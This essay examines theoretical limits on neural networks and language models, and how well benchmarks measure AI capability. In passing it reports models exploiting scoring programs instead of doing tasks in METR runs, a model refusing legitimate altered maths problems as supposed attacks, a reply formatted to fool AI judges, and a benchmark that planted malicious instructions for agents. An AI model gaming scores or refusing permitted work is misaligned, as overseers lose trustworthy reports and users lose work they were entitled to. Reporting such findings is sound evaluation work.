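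A network can compute exclusive-or if it has one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives an example in which the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2.

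| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | No |

Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units would be enough. But in 1969 nobody had a good general way to train networks that contained them, whereas single-layer networks had a learning rule guaranteed to find suitable weights if any existed. The method in the 1986 chapter compares the network's output with the right answer, passes the error backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. This method has no such guarantee, because it can settle on weights that are better than any close to them but still not good enough. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in their simulations. Developers still train neural networks with versions of this method, now called backpropagation.

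In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) complained that people had read *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, as proof that neural networks were dead, when it "really demonstrated something much less than this". He conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the field. He also recalled that even after years of work on perceptrons, he and Minsky sometimes needed years more to prove an intuition or discover that it was seriously flawed.

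Minsky and Papert's intuitions about bigger networks were largely wrong. In a 1971 report for funders, they wrote that virtually nothing was known about one type of network with a hidden layer, but they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron. In 1988 they still expected that networks trained by backpropagation would not scale up. Their theorem was about one machine, but readers could easily give their opinion about its successors the same authority, because both came from the same two experts.

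### What a transformer can do in one pass

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process their input tokens through a fixed number of layers. They generate each new token in one pass through those layers. The number of layers doesn't increase with the length of the problem, so if longer versions of a problem need more consecutive steps, a model that has to answer immediately should eventually fail.

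William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers that store numbers with limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They showed that in one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its gates can output the majority value of their inputs. TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting a list. Complexity theorists believe that it excludes many problems in which each step depends on the previous one.

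Keeping track of shuffled cups is one of these. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps the first and third, then the second and fifth, then the first and second. The order becomes CBADE, then CEADB, then ECADB. Anyone can easily find the final order by writing down the order after every swap, because each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. But if the theorists are right about TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth can give the final order in one pass for every list of swaps, however long.

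In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal then studied models that may write intermediate steps before answering. The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that, with a polynomial number of steps, these models can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial number of steps is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

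The proof has two directions. A transformer can imitate an ordinary computer by writing a record of each step and looking back through it to find what the computer last wrote at a given place in memory. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can carry out each pass of the transformer in polynomial time, so a transformer limited to polynomially many passes can solve only problems in P.

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The one-pass limit also applies only beyond a certain input length, which could be very long. One can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can handle problems of this type with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A model with dozens of layers might therefore handle quite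 a long list of swaps in one pass.

This is probably the most useful of the theorems, because it identifies a limit and a way past it. It is also consistent with the poor ARC scores of models that answered without extended reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the limit caused them. It would have failed as a forecast for language models in general, because people were already having models write out their steps before the proof appeared.

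### Errors that accumulate

Writing more steps gives a model more chances to go wrong, and LeCun's mathematical argument is based on this. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. An answer of *n* tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. He concluded that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

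The arithmetic is right. With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since reasoning models often correct themselves. If they correct 95% of their errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.05% per step, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

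| Share of errors caught and corrected | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | Practically never |
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Correcting a fixed share of errors therefore only postpones the collapse. It works better to check the work in pieces and redo any that fail. If a system divides 1,000 steps into 100 blocks of ten, and each block is right 90% of the time, a perfect test would let it complete the task every time with about 11% extra work. If the test misses 1% of the bad blocks, the whole task still succeeds about 90% of the time. Writing software with good automatic tests comes fairly close to these conditions, but planning a wedding doesn't, because it allows only one attempt.

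In November 2025, researchers at the company Cognizant and their colleagues ran a similar test on the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. A small language model solved the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. The software around the model prompted it for one move at a time, discarded suspicious answers and chose between the rest by voting. It also supplied the method, so the experiment tested the model's reliability, not its ability to work out the solution. Still, the model wrote its answers one token at a time, and LeCun's formula predicts certain failure on procedures this long.

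Results on ordinary work are less impressive but have improved fast. METR reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Under LeCun's formula, this means the uncorrected error rate had been halving at the same pace.

The same formula can be applied to the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. If accumulated errors explained every failure and all projects were equally long, the error rate would have had to fall by a factor of ln(0.025)/ln(0.413), or about 4.2, however many steps a project takes. Neither condition really holds, but the calculation shows that when success depends exponentially on the error rate, a moderate gain in reliability can turn a system that almost never finishes a long job into one that often does.

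### Learning human-like behaviour from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim, that building systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing required grows so fast with the size of the problem that it soon becomes infeasible.

They imagine an engineer who has a way of collecting examples of situations and what people did in them. From these, the engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that does something acceptable a little more often than chance:

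Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*).

*s* is a situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours acceptable in that situation, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too fast as the situation's size, *n*, grows. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable, a random choice is acceptable 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Because this requirement is so weak, a proof that it can't be met would be striking.

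The proof supposes that an efficient learning method exists and applies it to a different problem. In that problem, one is given labelled examples and a promise that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Earlier work had shown that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions. An efficient method for learning from the examples would solve it, so under those assumptions no such method exists.

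*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the flaw is in the examples. The engineer's method has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those sources are infeasible to learn from, such as the output of functions that cryptographers designed to look random. A method could fail on them and still learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, someone moving chess pieces mostly follows the rules of chess.

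Guerzhoy shows that one can replace human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. If the proof worked, it would therefore show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, though neural networks do it well. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so data about their behaviour must include some functions that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the data includes their written working, learning may become much easier. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour exactly and account for how real learning methods favour some patterns over others. The objection seems decisive against the proof as published,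 though Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof is beyond repair or that human-like AI is possible.

Van Rooij and colleagues add that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys". This claim is hard to test, because they could call a system a decoy however well it performed.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can learn every computable function. The paper assumes that a computable function gives the correct answer to every question, and it counts any disagreement between that function and the model as a hallucination. Any model used as a general problem solver will therefore hallucinate in this sense, which is wider than the usual one of making up something plausible and false.

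Proofs like this one rest on a diagonal argument, which is easy to see with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| "Correct" answer | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row lists the "correct" answers, each the opposite of one model's answer: Model 1's to the first question, Model 2's to the second and Model 3's to the third. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, and one can extend the table to any number of models. But the "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models, so the questions needn't resemble anything a user would ask.

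The theorem also does not establish how often a model is wrong. Suppose people ask question number *i* with probability 1/2ⁱ, and a model gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but a user will see an error only about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the inevitability result and proves that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes.

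That reassurance also depends on future questions coming from much the same source as the training data. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that some errors are unavoidable when the world keeps producing new situations. This seems to explain better why real models make things up about recent or obscure events, and it applies to people as well.

Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a model that replies "I don't know" has hallucinated unless that is the correct answer, though most users would disagree. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues blamed much of the hallucination seen in practice on tests that reward guessing. On a question with four options, a random guess scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Developers can change this scoring even if Xu and colleagues' result about computable functions holds.

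Looking things up may well reduce a model's errors, but the theorem still applies to a model combined with a fixed set of documents, because the combination is also a computable function. The theorem therefore doesn't support the practical advice some readers have drawn from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, takes it to reinforce the need for external aids, such as a system that looks up documents.

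### From a theorem to a forecast

Anyone who wants to use a theorem to predict what AI will fail to do should first check what it covers:

- **Does it cover a system with tools?** A result about what a network can compute unaided may not hold once the network can run a program.
- **Does it cover outside memory?** A harness that stores notes can give a model more room to work than the theorem assumed.
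- **Does it allow extra steps?** If the limit disappears when the model may write before it answers, developers will let it write.
- **Does it rule out approximate answers?** Finding the shortest round trip through many cities is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always finds it. But for cities on a flat map, there are methods that guarantee a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest, and a delivery company would rarely notice the difference.
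- **Does it cover typical cases?** A proof that some case must fail leaves open whether anyone will ever meet that case.
- **Do people escape the limit?** If they don't, the theorem can't show that a machine will be unable to do a person's job.

A few mathematical limits hold even when a model has ordinary software tools, more memory and more steps. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, so one can safely forecast that no future language model will do it. This rules out little in practice. A model can still give the right answer for a great many of the programs that people write and decline to answer for the others, and nobody has shown that a person could get every case right.

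## What passing a test shows, and what it does not

A pass is in one way better evidence than a failure. A faulty harness or answer key may cause a failure, but a system that genuinely passes a test can do the tasks in it, at least under those conditions. However, people usually want to know about more than the test tasks, such as whether a model that passes a law exam can give legal advice. The exam is weaker evidence of this for a model than for a law student, because exams for people leave out skills that nearly every candidate has. A bar exam doesn't test whether candidates can count the people in a photograph, because anyone who has learned that much law almost certainly can.

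### Right answers by the wrong route

A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon of interest from the task and scoring rule that stand in for it. In GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to solve the problems, and a model gets a point when its final number is right. A model that has seen a problem before might get the point without reasoning.

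A test score can greatly overstate a system's ability. Some benchmarks use an AI model to judge the answers, and one group of researchers attacked such judges with a "model" that gave the same reply to every instruction, formatted to confuse the judge. According to Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, this fooled even GPT-4 about 80% of the time, so a program that ignored every question could have got a good score.

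The shortcut is usually unintended, because training rewards a model for right answers however it arrives at them. When researchers tested BERT, an early language model, on whether one sentence follows from another, it relied mostly on clues such as the words "all" and "some", and it did badly on the questions where those clues didn't help.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to rule out cheap clues of this kind. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun, which refers to something different in each. The AI researcher Terry Winograd wrote the original example:

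- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

"They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell who is meant. A program that always chooses the first group mentioned, or the group that appears more often in books, will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing.

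*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge as an alternative to the Turing test that was supposed to be easy for people and to require, in principle, a deep understanding of the situation. Good schemas are hard to write, and the original collection has only 285 examples (*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, 2023).

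By 2019 several systems had scored above 90%. They were large language models that their developers had trained further on similar problems, including WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000. Levesque's design had blocked the simple shortcuts, but it couldn't stop a model from learning thousands of subtler regularities, such as which sorts of people are usually described as fearing violence.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that lenient scoring, leftover clues and knowledge picked up in training explained much of the apparent progress. They preferred to give credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. A model that gets 90% of individual sentences right makes 20 errors in 100 pairs, so it gets between 80 and 90 pairs right, depending on how often two errors fall in the same pair.

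In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that AI has beaten the challenge but don't conclude that machines now have common sense. Marcus is a co-author, so a reader might suspect that the standard was changed after machines met it. The complaint about clues left in the questions is fair, because it would have applied whatever the scores. But anyone who thinks the 2019 models lacked common sense has to admit that the test never required it, and that the experts who thought it did were wrong.

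### Contamination and altered questions

Training on thousands of similar problems is legitimate if the developer discloses it. Contamination, which Marcus suspected in the image bet, is worse because the test itself was in the training data, often by accident. Fodor cites a study in which GPT-4 had learned five of seven public datasets well enough to generate accurate samples from them. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones.

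A drop like that is suspicious, but it proves contamination only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The argument over a better-known test, GSM-Symbolic, was partly about this.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates. They could then produce many versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) explains. The reasoning stays the same, so a model that understood the original should do equally well on the variants. The researchers tested 25 models and reported consistent drops in scores, generally of one to nine percentage points.

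They also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Additions like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were not capable of genuine reasoning.

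That conclusion was too broad. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 models whose parameters anyone can download, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also noticed that the variants tended to use larger numbers than the original problems. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants, so some of the drop may have come from harder arithmetic. Of the eight models, some lost track of which quantity was which, and others were bad at arithmetic.

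These criticisms apply to the changed names and numbers, but they don't explain the mistakes on the kiwi problem, where the arithmetic is no harder. A schoolchild might make the same mistake, though, by assuming that a teacher who mentions small kiwis wants them left out.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that the best current models mostly no longer have this problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) takes problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and alters the structure of the text in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Downloadable models did much worse, and some, including Qwen3, scored zero on certain alterations.

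Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had mostly refused to attempt the problems, apparently because it misidentified the strange text as an attack. Refusals are a nuisance for users, but they are not evidence that the model had memorized the original problems.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the 100 problems from Mirzadeh and colleagues. It applies seven kinds of change at increasing strength to show whether a model gets worse and how quickly. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format. An earlier study had found that just reordering the information in a problem could cut accuracy by more than 30%.

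The models still did badly when a question had no valid answer, especially if it rested on an impossible premise, such as someone with five apples eating eight. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, since clients often ask questions that rest on a mistake. Ordinary maths tests would never reveal it because every question in them has an answer.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues wanted to know how often people who build benchmarks check what they measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. The papers dated from 2018 to 2024. These were some of the findings:

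| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what it wants to measure | 78.2% |
| It offers evidence that the benchmark measures this | 53.4% |
| It compares scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| It uses error estimates or statistical tests to compare scores | 16.0% |
| The tasks are complete pieces of real work | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of a contested concept, such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks with the same name could reasonably differ. Another common fault was using whatever questions were already available. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore does not predict how the model will handle awkward numbers.

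The percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark's validity doesn't depend on how much its designers defended it. When two of the experts reviewed the same paper, they disagreed fairly often. Conference papers also leave out many benchmarks that AI companies make for themselves, and those could be better or worse.

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, though contamination has probably inflated its scores. They object mainly when people treat the results as evidence of logical reasoning. Most overreading of benchmarks happens this way, when people describe a decent measure of one ability as a measure of something grander.

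Researchers can also look for mislabeled tests by comparing scores across tests. Models that do well on one test of reasoning should do well on another (convergent validity), and rankings should agree less closely between a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, those with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular benchmark of social bias, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

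Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, which may partly reflect a general ability. But the sample ranged from models with half a billion parameters to models with 685 billion, and a large, well-trained model will usually beat a tiny one at everything, even if the tests measure quite separate skills. Similarly, among children of all ages, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. The study is better evidence that the labels are unreliable than that a single ability lies behind the scores.

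### Can benchmarks measure general competence?

Fodor goes further than Bean and colleagues and argues that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate general cognitive ability. He gives three main reasons.

Developers choose training data and methods that raise a model's test scores, and a score becomes a worse measure of anything else when people try to raise it. Psychologists see this with IQ tests, where coaching improves a person's score but makes it a poorer predictor of how they will do at other tasks. Developers can train a model for a test far more thoroughly than anyone can coach a person.

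Fodor's next reason is that a task may require intelligence from people but not from machines. Chess is the standard example. A program's strength at chess doesn't show that it would be good at anything else, although people long thought of chess as a mark of general intelligence. He thinks benchmark designers keep assuming, without checking, that a task that requires intelligence from people also requires it from machines.

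Models that do well on a benchmark often fail when someone changes the questions slightly. In one of Fodor's examples, GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some versions of a test about other people's false beliefs and 0% on two others. In another, models predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than experts did. A model trained on text with the letters in reverse order did slightly better still, so the models were apparently not reading the papers as a scientist would.

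Shortcuts are a poor explanation of success on many tests that are both new and different from one another. Suppose that a model without real ability had a 30% chance of passing any new test by some trick. If ten such tests were independent, it would have about one chance in 170,000 of passing all ten. Real tests aren't fully independent, because a trick that works on one multiple-choice exam may work on another. But it is hard to think of a single trick that would work on a science exam, an unfamiliar game without instructions, and a repair to a large program.

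This reply has become much stronger in mathematics since Fodor's paper came out in February 2025. He reasonably suspected that models might do well on FrontierMath by using complex but superficial methods of guessing, since each problem has a numerical answer and nobody marks the reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the recent achievements of AI. A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so a lucky guess would not pass, and a model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

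Much of Fodor's evidence of fragility is also dated, because it concerns GPT-4 and older models. He is still right that machines may reach an answer differently from people, but a different method can work well, as it does in chess programs.

His doubts about other kinds of work are better justified. Good results on varied tests support a conclusion about the kinds of tasks tested, and most tests consist of short, clear tasks with checkable answers. Passing twenty new exams like these would not show much about whether a model can run a project for a month.

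### Right once and right every time

An average score can hide unreliability even on the kind of task that a test covers. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure this. It has 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. In one, the system must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

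The prompts come in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains the main measure, which Kelly and colleagues write as family pass⁴. A model succeeds on a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Many other benchmarks use pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, or pass@4, the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts succeeds.

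DeepMind ran each prompt six times. The usual way to estimate a model's chance of four right answers in a row from six attempts is to consider every possible choice of four. There are 15, and if the model got five of its six attempts right, 5 of the 15 contain no mistake. The estimate for that prompt is therefore one in three, although the model was right 83% of the time.

If a model had the same chance *p* of being right on every attempt, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right with probability *p*¹⁶. The real results were better than that:

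| | Right on a single attempt | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Range of the top five models | 96–98% | 52–72% | 80.5–92.4% |

The top five models averaged 85.8%, down from 97%. Independent errors would have caused a much larger drop, so the models' mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. If all of Astra's errors fell in the 7.6% of families where it failed, it would get about 29% of the answers in those families wrong.

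How a model's errors are spread matters a lot to a user. Imagine two models that are each right 97.5% of the time. One has a 2.5% chance of error on everything, and the other is perfect on nine families in ten but wrong a quarter of the time on the tenth. The first would get a clean result on 67% of families and the second on 90%. But if the user runs every prompt three times and accepts the majority answer, the first model's error rate falls from 2.5% to about 0.2%, while the second's falls only to 1.6%, because repetition corrects random slips much better than it corrects a real weakness. With the second model, the user would do better to find out which tasks it is bad at and give those to someone else.

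The main weakness of these models is vision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

The exam doesn't show how often models fail at simple questions in general. A seed prompt qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd, and the categories came from mistakes that people had posted on social media. The five models were older than the leaders in the final results, so the leaders weren't bound to fail. Still, the best models would probably be more consistent on 544 simple questions picked at random from what people ask chatbots.

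People did worse on the exam than its name suggests. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed prompt correctly, but the raters averaged only 90.8%, below the top models' 96–98%. Some of their mistakes were presumably careless. Nobody seems to have asked people to answer all four versions four times each, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. It is fair to conclude that the best models still have some blind spots that someone relying on their exam scores would not expect.

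The weaker models had a more serious problem. Claude Fable 5.2 got a clean result on 73.7% of families, while the lowest-scoring of the 18 models did so on only 18.6%. Yet all the models whose results DeepMind chose to plot could solve at least 98.5% of families when given several tries. A test that counts the best of several attempts would hardly have distinguished the weaker models from the leaders.

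### From tests to work

A model's test result can be valid, uncontaminated and consistent, and the model's work can still disappoint an employer. To find out how well passing a test predicts useful work, one would ideally grade the same piece of work both by the test and by an employer's standards. METR did this in August 2025, when it had an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, then ran the projects' automatic tests on the code and reviewed it by hand.

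The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the projects to use as it stood. Even when the main function worked, the agent had often left out documentation or tests of its own, or written code that would be hard to maintain. A benchmark that used only the automatic tests would have counted that 38% as complete successes.

This was a small study of a model that is now old, so the numbers are no guide to current agents. The code that passed was also useful, since a programmer could have finished it. But the reason for the gap is likely to last. Automatic tests check only what somebody thought to check and could express as a program, while a colleague who reviews the code also applies unwritten standards. If developers train models against the automatic tests, the models may improve faster at passing them than at meeting those unwritten standards.

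More recent results support the same conclusion, though less directly. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched in November 2026, tests agents on 100 chores such as reconciling expenses, booking venues and answering long email threads. Its designers modelled the tasks on more than 10 million real interactions with agents, and filled the workspace with outdated records, receipts and sometimes malicious instructions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%. The same model has the top score on the GPQA Diamond leaderboard, 96.3%.

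ShellBench is itself a test, and its different tasks may simply be harder, so the 34 points between those scores do not measure the gap between tests and work. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley study in which models scored below 25% on tasks from more than 50 industries, and the record on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index is 41.3%. Scores on work-like tests evidently depend a great deal on which work the designers chose and how strictly they marked it.

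The comparison does rule out using the science exam as a substitute. An office manager who chose Astra for its 96.3% and left it to handle the expenses unsupervised would be unpleasantly surprised. Across all the models and harnesses on ShellBench, 15.7% of attempts also failed at least one safety check, a kind of mistake that a model can't make on a multiple-choice exam.

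## How to choose a capability test and interpret its result

An office manager who wants to know whether an AI agent can handle expenses should test it on that task. Most of the difficulty is avoiding mistakes that would make even this test misleading. Each precaution takes time or money, so it helps to know why it is needed.

### Before the test

The manager should first write down the claim, including which systems it covers, what tools they may use, what standard they must meet and by what date. "AI can't do bookkeeping" could mean that a free chatbot can't do it today or that no machine that could ever be built will do it.

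The next step is to write down what would change if the system passed and what would change if it failed. If the manager will keep the human bookkeeper either way, running the test is pointless. When the purpose is to settle a belief, the equivalent step is to write down a numerical forecast.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows why it helps to put numbers in a forecast. In January, the best model could complete, half the time, software tasks that would take a person about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. If she had predicted only "rapid progress", she could have counted the same result as a success.

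### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should be as close as possible to the ability in question. When Hong gave real office work to the two models at the top of Epoch AI's general index, both fell short of the employee standard, so even a very broad measure of ability can't replace a test on tasks from the job.

Some tasks also need to be harder than current systems can manage. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 but couldn't find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on wider evidence for this. The tasks shouldn't all be so hard that every system scores zero, because the scores then can't distinguish a system that nearly succeeds from one that is nowhere close.

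A model is unlikely to have trained on new tasks. Using several variants of each task keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky wording.

A human baseline means little without a description of the people tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project.

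### Running it and reporting the result

Testers should fix the elicitation budget in advance. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the harness until they got the result they wanted. METR chooses and adjusts its harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set.

Repeated runs show how reliable a system is, but they are a poor substitute for more tasks. METR runs each task six times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A tester limited to 60 attempts will therefore usually learn more about a model's average success from 30 tasks run twice than from ten tasks run six times.

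Successes need checking too, because a tester who investigates only failures will tend to overrate the model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In such runs, the model may have exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

A test report should include the cost per task, because a method that works at $5,000 per task may be useless to a small office. It should also include the uncertainty in the score and, if possible, the trend. Running the same test on models from six and twelve months earlier is a cheap way to measure the trend. A score of 40% suggests much faster progress ahead if last year's models scored 5% than if they scored 38%.

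It is sensible not to depend on a single test, even a good one. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and earlier trends, and added a few tests of its own. This gave it several kinds of evidence, though much of it came from the developer. Several groups have instead tried to combine many results mathematically.

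### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human takes to do the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR starts by paying several people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

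The AI model then attempts all the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β.

According to Metavert, METR estimated in a May 2026 report that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.5 hours at 80%. Both estimates were very uncertain, with ranges of 5 to 61 hours at 50% and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes at 80%. METR thought the companies' unreleased models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

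If a single curve passes through both published figures, 50% success at 12 hours and 80% at 1.5 hours, it also gives the model's chance of success at other task lengths. Going from 12 hours to 1.5 hours halves the task length three times and raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, so each halving multiplies the odds by the cube root of 4, or about 1.59.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the curve |
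|---|---|
| 48 hours | 28% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
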